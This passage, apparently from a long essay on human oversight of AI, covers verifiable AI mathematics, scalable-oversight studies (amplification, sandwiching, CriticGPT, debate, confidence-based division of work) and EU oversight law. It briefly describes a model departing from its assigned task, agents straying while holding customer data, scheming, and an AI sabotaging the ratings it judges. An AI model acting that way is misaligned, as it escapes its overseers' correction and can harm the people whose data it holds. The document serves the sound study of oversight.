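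It is fairly clear who answers for errors. Alman and Vassilevska Williams take full responsibility for their paper, as does *Flows in High Degree Places*. OpenAI withdrew its own faulty papers, and had already accepted responsibility for the correctness of earlier results in a statement to Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). But mathematicians also expect authors to credit earlier work, and a paper can pass Lean's checks without crediting the people whose ideas it uses.

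### Solving and understanding

Even before the October release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that AI can solve major problems but argues that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster will break this process. They also point out that supervisors choose problems for students partly to develop their skills, so people could also become less able to ask new questions. Bainbridge had a similar worry about later generations of operators who never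 did the manual work.

In 2026, Proofs and Prompts published *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, with replies by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind and the mathematician M. Levent Doğan. Nguyen argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He adds that having to interpret AI proofs may force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding. Doğan agrees that understanding is the aim, but objects that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing papers.

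Nguyen's point about borrowed theorems is sound, but somebody usually understands each part of a long human proof, because somebody wrote it. Many of the October manuscripts had parts that nobody understood at first. Doğan's objection shows that the problem is older than AI, but that doesn't make it less serious. If universities already reward the proxy too much, a machine that produces it easily will make the problem worse unless universities change what they reward.

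The loss for students may be smaller than the medallists fear. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign their letter, describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11 (Gowers, 2026, *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*). The attempt failed, but Gowers discovered a general rule about the differences between successive powers. More than 200 years earlier, Euler had solved the case Gowers started with, so a student can learn a great deal from a problem that has already been solved. But the student has to keep working on it without looking up the answer, which is harder when an AI can supply one in minutes.

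### Verifiable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Formal mathematics is an extreme example of verifiable work. A developer can train a model on millions of attempted proofs marked by a proof assistant's kernel, and a user can check the finished proof with the same kernel. Neither has such a test for a foreign policy paper, which probably makes the AI worse at writing one and its mistakes harder for a supervisor to find.

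People should therefore stop using their limited attention on steps a reliable checker can handle. Having Lean check a proof instead of a human reader saves time, as review by agents does, but it also makes logical errors less likely to get through. People can then concentrate on the formal statement and on whether the result is worth having.

Many jobs have some verifiable parts. Suppose a ministry asks an AI to design a housing benefit. Software could prove that earning more never leaves a household with less money, but not that the benefit is generous enough or that tenants should come before first-time buyers. Those choices have no correct answer, and the analysts in the farming-cooperative trial often deferred on choices like them. If officials sign off the whole scheme because the formula passed its checks, they approve those choices in name only.

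A ministry might also be tempted to replace an aim it can't check with one it can. The medallists' complaint about proxies applies here too, with much higher stakes. If the ministry asked the AI to minimise the number of households in arrears, the AI might recommend rules that let landlords evict tenants sooner. The figures would be accurate and the software could verify them, but more people would lose their homes.

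Even when the aim is right, people can check a result without supervising the system that produced it. The 3SUM proof is valid whatever else the model wrote in its 16 million tokens, so mathematicians can trust the theorem without reading them. The model had also departed from its assigned task, which the proof alone would not have revealed. In this case the departure led to a major discovery, but an agent that strays from its task while it has access to a company's customer records could do lasting damage and still hand in correct work.

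## People using AI to judge the work of AI

Proof checkers can't verify that a summary is fair or a safety test well designed, so AI companies rely on people's judgements to train and evaluate their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The first model therefore also learns from the raters' mistakes, and Mitchell and colleagues see the same risk in approvals from tired users.

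Human raters were missing mistakes in 2024. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran an AI critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without a critique marked down only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The 24 per cent figure covers only answers the critic flagged, so it is not the error rate for the whole set, but many of those faults would otherwise have stayed in the training data.

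The proposed answer is to give raters an AI assistant, so the overseer becomes a human-AI team. Researchers call this scalable or amplified oversight. Augmentation, meaning that the team outperforms raters working alone, does not by itself justify this approach, because a company that cares only about accuracy would drop the raters if the assistant did better without them.

### Iterated amplification

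Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building such a team up gradually. Their method, iterated amplification, starts with a person and an untrained model and repeats four steps:

1. The person breaks a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the hard question.
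4. The developer trains the model to give the team's answer by itself.

Suppose the question is whether a hospital's hundred-page building plan is safe in a fire. At first the model can only learn answers the person gives unaided, such as how wide a particular door is. The person can then use the model's answers to work out whether a ward has two usable exits, and the model learns that too. Later the person can ask about whole floors. The person also decides how to weigh the answers, for example how much evacuation delay is acceptable, so the model is supposed to learn people's values along with the skill.

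If the person asks five questions each time and the model learns perfectly, the model does the work of one person after the first round, six people (one coordinator and five helpers) after the second, and 3,906 after the sixth.

The method assumes that at every stage the person and the current model together are good enough to train the next one. Suppose the final answer is right only if all five partial answers are, and each is right 99 per cent of the time. The team is then right 95 per cent of the time. If the next model learns from those answers and the person again combines five of them, accuracy falls to 78 per cent, and to 28 per cent a round later. To stop the error rate from growing, the person would have to find and fix about four in five of the wrong partial answers, or about nine in ten if each final answer combined ten partial answers instead of five.

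Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. But a fixed program broke up the questions in place of a person, so the experiment did not test whether people can break up real ones.

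Breaking a question into pieces may not always let people judge an AI's answer to it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some of the pieces will be hard to judge too, such as how much one experiment reveals about whether a new model is scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). Experts could disagree about that, and a mistake would undermine any conclusion that relied on the experiment. Breaking up the question still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

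Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a single round with real people. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks and answered them, leaving people to supply answers where it was unsure. People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions, and did not change on three sets of questions about deception. Sensible subtasks can leave out the most important question. Given a conversation about gardening, the model wrote subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously. The effect sizes are rough because the test had only 122 questions from eight sources.

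### Sandwiching experiments

To find out whether an assistant helps, researchers need questions that the overseer can't answer but somebody else can. In 2021, Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the model to get the best results they can without consulting an expert, and the experts then score the results. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound advice from a model trained on both good research and nonsense.

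In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version that used answer keys instead of experts. People chatted with an unreliable model while answering exam questions on specialised subjects, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
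| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Both tasks showed complementarity, but confidence rose even more than accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose 26 points, from 54 to 80 per cent, while accuracy rose 18 points. When the researchers combined the participants' answers, 19 per cent of the exam answers with the highest possible confidence (99 per cent) were wrong. An overseer who did further checks only on low-confidence answers would have missed all of these errors.

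The experiment was also easier than real oversight. Participants learned the right answer after every question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked, and the 2022 model made plenty of errors for them to correct. Each task had only four participants, because the researchers had excluded one person from each group who, without help, did far better than the rest.

### CriticGPT

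OpenAI tried assisted review on its own training data. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on faults in code. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. Contractors then rated critiques without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT still caught more of the planted bugs than they did. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63 per cent of the time. But CriticGPT also raised more false alarms, reporting bugs that did not exist or flagging trivial problems.

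In the team condition, reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though more than unaided reviewers did. Reviewers often deleted comments and less often added any, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms, as the radiologists in the Swedish trial may have done. This is still useful, because CriticGPT on its own could avoid false alarms only by becoming less thorough. Raters did not seem to value the reduction in false alarms much. They preferred the teams' critiques to unaided reviewers' critiques 60 per cent of the time, slightly less often than they preferred CriticGPT's.

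The critic gave no significant help with harder code. Reviewers had 20 minutes to decide which of two competition programs worked, without running either. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic was at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had made many attempts at each problem to find a working solution, while the critic had only one attempt to find the flaw.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was beginning to bring such critics into its training process. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. Companies may use these methods without publishing the details, but then outsiders can't tell how well the methods work.

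### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind made complementarity an explicit goal for oversight in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked people and an AI to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for the majority vote of several human raters.

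Jain and colleagues then gave people only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. On these, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and people 71.3 per cent. The gain from dividing the work this way is:

gain = share of cases given to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

The gain in overall accuracy is 14.6 per cent of 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points, which brings accuracy to 89.3 per cent. People who were worse than the AI on the whole set still improved the result because the researchers used their judgments only where the AI was weak.

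A weakness of this arrangement is that even perfect raters could correct only about 47 per cent of the AI's errors. The AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125 were in sentences on which it was confident, which no person would check.

### Evidence instead of verdicts

The DeepMind researchers also varied the help people got with the doubtful sentences. One group worked alone, and nine others saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict or confidence. Average accuracy clearly improved only when people saw the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

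When the AI's verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for unaided raters. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters (64.0 against 61.5 per cent, a difference that could be chance). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. On-screen warnings that the AI could be mistaken did not prevent this drop in accuracy.

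A quotation from a source can help a rater even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose Gemini writes that a bridge opened in 1932, and the AI checking this claim calls it false because it found a page saying that builders finished the bridge in 1931. A rater who reads the quotation can see that finishing and opening are different events, but would have to trust the verdict or start again if shown only the word "inaccurate".

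With evidence, the majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5 per cent of the time, and overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. This is one of the few cases of complementarity in which the AI is clearly better than the people. The overall figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, and some raters had practised in earlier rounds.

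With practice, raters working alone had improved so much by a later round that dividing the cases gave 90.3 per cent accuracy without any assistance. Showing them evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A company might therefore gain as much from training its raters as from giving them an assistant.

### Whether help raises the correction rate

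Rishub Jain, who helped lead the DeepMind study, also led two attempts to extend it to other kinds of work, and both were disappointing. In the study by Xu and colleagues, which covered knowledge, long texts and deception, people were right 49.9 per cent of the time and the AI 68.9 per cent. Dividing the cases between people and the AI according to the AI's confidence raised accuracy to 69.3 per cent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. On the questions about deception, the AI was as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence didn't help identify which cases to give to people.

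In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI models and plans for unsafe actions. People and models were about equally accurate, which should have been ideal for teamwork. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet would have been right 78.0 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for Sonnet alone.

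The researchers tried two kinds of help. Some people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification, in random order. Others worked through subtasks that Gemini had prepared and often already filled in. The published percentages translate into these numbers per 1,000 items, taking the majority answer of three people:

| | AI wrong, people right | AI right, people wrong | People's accuracy |
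|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 127 | 155 | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 71 | 107 | 61.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 132 | 142 | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 80 | 69 | 64.5% |

Help made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. When Sonnet was wrong, the share of cases people got right fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. For Gemini, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a company that measured only accuracy would not have noticed that its overseers were catching about 40 per cent fewer of the AI's errors. For detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with candidate answers and 84.9 per cent with subtasks.

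Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On questions about lying models, when Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time, even though they could not see which answer Sonnet favoured. Working through subtasks raised people's reported confidence and lowered their correction rate.

Shi and colleagues do not treat these comparisons as causal, and the groups may have differed in other ways. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting, which probably made their help worse. The raters were paid crowd workers, not specialists. Neither kind of help was the evidence-only kind that had worked at DeepMind, so the results count against showing people answers, but not against assistance in general.

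Shi and colleagues tested whether choosing between the answers afterwards would help the teams, using 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination with hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the answers of whichever was better overall, the people or the AI. People knew many things the AI did not, but nobody could tell in advance what those things were.

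### Judges who hear both sides

Another way to avoid a single persuasive verdict is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people in five experiments. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the judges in each experiment began with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again.

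Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for a right or wrong answer. Combining several judges' votes after a debate, weighted by confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3 per cent, but discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

These gains are less impressive than they look. Guessing between two statements gives 50 per cent accuracy, so judges who started at 41 per cent would have gained nearly nine points if the debate had merely confused them into guessing. The judges with a single adviser started close to 50 per cent, so guessing would have barely changed their score. Debate did not help in the DeepMind experiment, where raters who saw two opposing arguments about each sentence did no better than those without help, perhaps because there was so much to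 read.

Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy here than in some of the other experiments. Of the judges who had read debates, 61.3 per cent were right, compared with 74 per cent of those who were at least 75 per cent confident. A company could accept the confident judgements and send the rest to someone else, but about a quarter of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

### When the assistant shares the errors of the system it judges

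An AI assistant may have learned from much the same material as the system it is helping a person review, so it may miss the same faults. Using a model from another company only partly solves this. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between those of people and models. The earlier image-classification study found much the same pattern. People's errors become less independent of an AI's once they see its answers.

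Shared errors are especially harmful in training. If five raters each misjudge 20 per cent of cases independently, their majority vote is wrong in only about 6 per cent. If the same assistant leads all five to make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong in 20 per cent, and the model being trained consistently learns what raters fail to notice. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but acknowledged the risk that critics could introduce new biases while removing old ones. They did not test this by training a model on the assisted ratings.

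Voting therefore protects against careless raters but not against a faulty assistant. A company could reduce the risk by having some raters work without the assistant and comparing their judgements with those of the assisted raters. If the unaided raters kept finding a kind of fault that the assisted raters missed, the assistant would probably be the cause.

### When the AI judge is better than the team

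In several of these experiments, the AI alone was the best judge or close to it. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, and GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 84.9 per cent of the time before reading any debate. People who had read a debate chose correctly 57.6 per cent of the time. The comparison is unfair to the people, because the researchers deliberately recruited many with false beliefs, but the gap is wide. Debate did not reliably help the AI judges either. It raised GPT-5.2's score to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. More capable systems will probably make the judge's task harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of oversight in four games, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

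Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even if AI judges become more accurate overall. First, an AI may have weak spots that people don't share. Second, people have to confirm what they want, especially in new situations. Third, an AI capable of sabotaging the ratings should not be the only judge. The first reason holds only while people can find those weak spots. The second is stronger, though people in the farming-cooperative trial readily let an AI settle choices that depend on someone's priorities. The third applies even if people are no more accurate than the AI, but they must be able to notice sabotage, and assisted raters were worse at recognising unsafe plans.

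People might do more good by checking the AI judge than by sharing its work. In the DeepMind data, about 8 per cent of the AI's confident verdicts were wrong, so specialists who checked 200 of them at random would expect to find about 15 errors, perhaps enough to reveal a pattern. They could spend hours on each verdict, which raters with thousands to get through cannot do. Random checks would also cover the confident errors that are missed when people review only the cases the AI is unsure about.

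Such checks work only while someone can establish the right answer independently of the AI. Jain and colleagues expect this to become harder as models improve. Sandwiching experiments have the same limit because they need experts who know more than the model. Once no one can establish the answer independently, people would have to rely on what they can still verify, such as quotations, tests and proofs.

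No one in these experiments was accountable for a wrong judgement. Most of the raters were anonymous and worked for an hour or two, and it would be unreasonable to blame them for a fault in a model trained on thousands of such ratings. The developer should be responsible, because it chooses the raters, the assistant and how much checking to pay for.

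## Laws that require a person to oversee automated decisions

The law often requires a bank that scores loan applicants automatically to have a person oversee the system or take part in the decision, whereas AI companies can choose how far to rely on human raters. The European Union has two of the most influential rules of this kind. Both give people the power to intervene, but neither specifies how often they must catch the system's errors.

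### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration. Its text on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider builds some safeguards into the system and identifies others for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

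As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable these people to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The list covers two of the four conditions of effective oversight, causal power and epistemic access, better than the other two, self-control and fitting intentions. A reviewer with two minutes for each case could still approve almost everything, even with a well-designed screen, a clear manual and a working override button.

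The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences and note that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of the bias. But much of it depends on things the deployer controls, such as workload and targets. Awareness may not help much either. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, on-screen warnings that the AI could be wrong did not protect raters from the bias.

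Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds little if the second person tends to trust the first. An explanatory passage in the Act, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the system's operator. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

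None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (summarised in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The rules for these uses, which are listed in Annex III of the Act, will now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Rules for other high-risk systems follow in 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 14.

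### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older rule that already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the person has explicitly consented, but the organisation must still let them ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

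Article 14 will require oversight of a high-risk system whether or not anyone complains. Article 22 gives rights to the person affected, but only if no person was properly involved in the decision, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee sign each decision. European guidance, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), rules this out by requiring oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The consultation document acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined "meaningful".

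The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of the problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to justify its score under Article 22, and the lender could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even when the lender formally makes the final decision.

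Cases where a low credit score conflicts with the applicant's file can help show whether a lender draws strongly on the score. For example, the score may still count a debt that the applicant has repaid. A loan officer who refuses applicants in such cases is probably following the score. Refusing nearly everyone with a low score doesn't prove that the lender draws strongly on it, because an officer who read every file might find the same unpaid debts that lowered the score.

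### Green's case against oversight rules

The legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be meaningful. According to Green, these policies wrongly assume that people can do the oversight demanded of them, when most of the evidence suggests they can't.

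Some of that evidence comes from real use. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overruling algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Letting people overrule an algorithm can therefore add bias as well as remove it.

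Green's more distinctive argument is that the rules do harm, even though they look like extra protection. Officials worried about a flawed algorithm can approve it on condition that a person checks it. If the person can't catch the flaws, the public gets the flawed algorithm and a false sense of security. Front-line staff may then take the blame for a system their superiors chose.

In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided the estimate did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green objects that a risk score is pointless unless it changes some sentences. This objection is slightly too strong, since a judge can give weight to a character reference without letting it decide the case. But the court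 had no way of knowing whether judges could treat a risk score the same way.

Green instead proposes that government agencies justify an algorithm before using it. Green would ban some uses. For the rest, the agency should consider how reliable the algorithm is and how much the decision requires individual judgement. A reliable algorithm could make most of the routine decisions by itself. If the agency wants people and an algorithm to decide together, it should first show in experiments that people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve. It would then publish its justification, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

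The argument about false security depends on what would happen without the oversight rule. The rule does harm if agencies would otherwise reject the flawed algorithm, but if they would use it anyway with nobody checking, even a weak check may prevent some errors. The evidence on whether people can catch an algorithm's errors is also mixed. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. This supports testing each arrangement separately, as Walter (2023) also recommends, more than assuming that people will generally fail.

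### Contestability, records and liability

One reply to Green is that a legal duty can be valuable even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. *Better together*, an article on human oversight and fairness in the AI Act, counts accountability, empathy and equal treatment as parts of fairness. Someone refused a loan may need a person with authority to hear the complaint, a record of how the lender reached its decision, and an organisation that must answer for that decision.

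The complaint can supply information that the original reviewer lacked. Suppose an applicant is refused a loan because the credit file confuses them with a namesake who went bankrupt. A loan officer could approve hundreds of such refusals without noticing the mistake, but could correct it in minutes once the applicant pointed it out. Experiments that measure only what reviewers notice unprompted do not capture this benefit.

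Legal duties also let courts examine whether oversight was carried out as required. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm and someone questions compliance, how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter. That could encourage employers to train staff properly, but also to produce paperwork showing that the overseer was at fault.

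Putting a person in the process doesn't guarantee these benefits. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to demand a review, and that those who demand one may wait a long time while the harm continues. The EU has also withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for claimants to get evidence. Under Article 22, meaningful human involvement removes the specific right to contest an automated decision. Removing it makes sense if the first reviewer did a good job, but an applicant whose reviewer was careful and still wrong may need that right just as much.

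### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*). A person formally made the decision, but the people affected had little chance to object. Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that the algorithm gave a score from 0 to 8 to each of 24 pieces of information, including age, gender, disability and answers from an interview. When a clerk asked about the main obstacle to finding work, the computer listed 22 possible answers.

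The algorithm put 2 per cent of people in the first group, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. A person's group determined what help they could apply for, and those in the third were excluded from most programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that people in the third group also had no right of appeal.

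The system was supposed to advise clerks, who would make the final decision, but many treated the computer's decision as final. Others used it as one part of a broader assessment, or adjusted the result to suit what the unemployed person wanted, so a changed result did not necessarily mean that a clerk had corrected an error.

Automation bias may explain some of this, but the clerks' working conditions also discouraged them from intervening. The rules made it hard to change someone's group, and the government kept the scoring method secret. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, argues that earlier research focused on people's mental limitations and neglected the conditions in which caseworkers supervise algorithms. If so, Green is right that the clerks were a poor safeguard, but different rules might have made them a better one.

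The Polish Ombudsman, an official who defends citizens' rights, challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal. The Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that the system violated data protection standards, and a later government withdrew it. The ability to contest the system mattered in the end, but it came from an outside institution with legal powers, not from the clerks' formal authority. Green's procedure would have applied that kind of scrutiny before the system was used.

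### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants for jobs and loans. They did sums for five minutes and decided how much money to give back to someone who had lent to them. The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well applicants would do. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left out the last two.

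Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers told them which version they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. With its advice, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

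Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a form of under-reliance, rather than automation bias, because the professionals often ignored the AI. Even when it graded the first applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. But people who reject much of an AI's advice can still absorb its bias. If advice raises someone's chance of selection from 50 to 55 per cent, it changes one choice in 20, and each of those choices could look reasonable by itself.

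However, nobody had given the professionals the job of preventing discrimination. They earned more when the applicants they chose did well, and the generic AI was more accurate in the researchers' tests, at about 91 to 92 per cent compared with 84.5 per cent for the fair one. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In this experiment, a warning and the power to refuse were not enough. Overseers with training, clear instructions and no financial reason to discriminate might do better.

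### Teachers correcting wrong marks

In a simpler experiment, the overseers could easily work out the right answer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw work with only one, which deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI, and asked what mark they would give.

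A teacher who left the mark alone would be three points out. These were the average distances from the right mark:

| | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Mark too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error remaining in harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). The label made no significant difference to lenient marks. The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

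Much of the error remained in every group, which matters more than the effect of the AI label. Teachers closed at most about half of the gap, even though they could have found the right mark by counting ticks. Some may have disagreed that each answer deserved equal credit, and they had little reason to take trouble because the student was imaginary and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. On the other hand, real marking is less clear-cut and teachers get tired.

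The results also show that a right to complain mainly helps with errors that harm the person being assessed. A student who gets 5 instead of 8 has a reason to object, and so does an applicant wrongly refused a loan. Nobody is likely to object to a mark that is three points too high, so catching those errors depends entirely on the reviewer.

### How a regulator could tell a real check from a nominal one

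*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that reviewers have training, a manual and an override button, but it can't show whether they notice errors.

Override rates are cheap to collect, and Green reports that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But the rate alone says little. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong, and three reviewers each check them all:

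| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files | 50 | 45 | 5 | 94% |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 5 | 45 | 86% |

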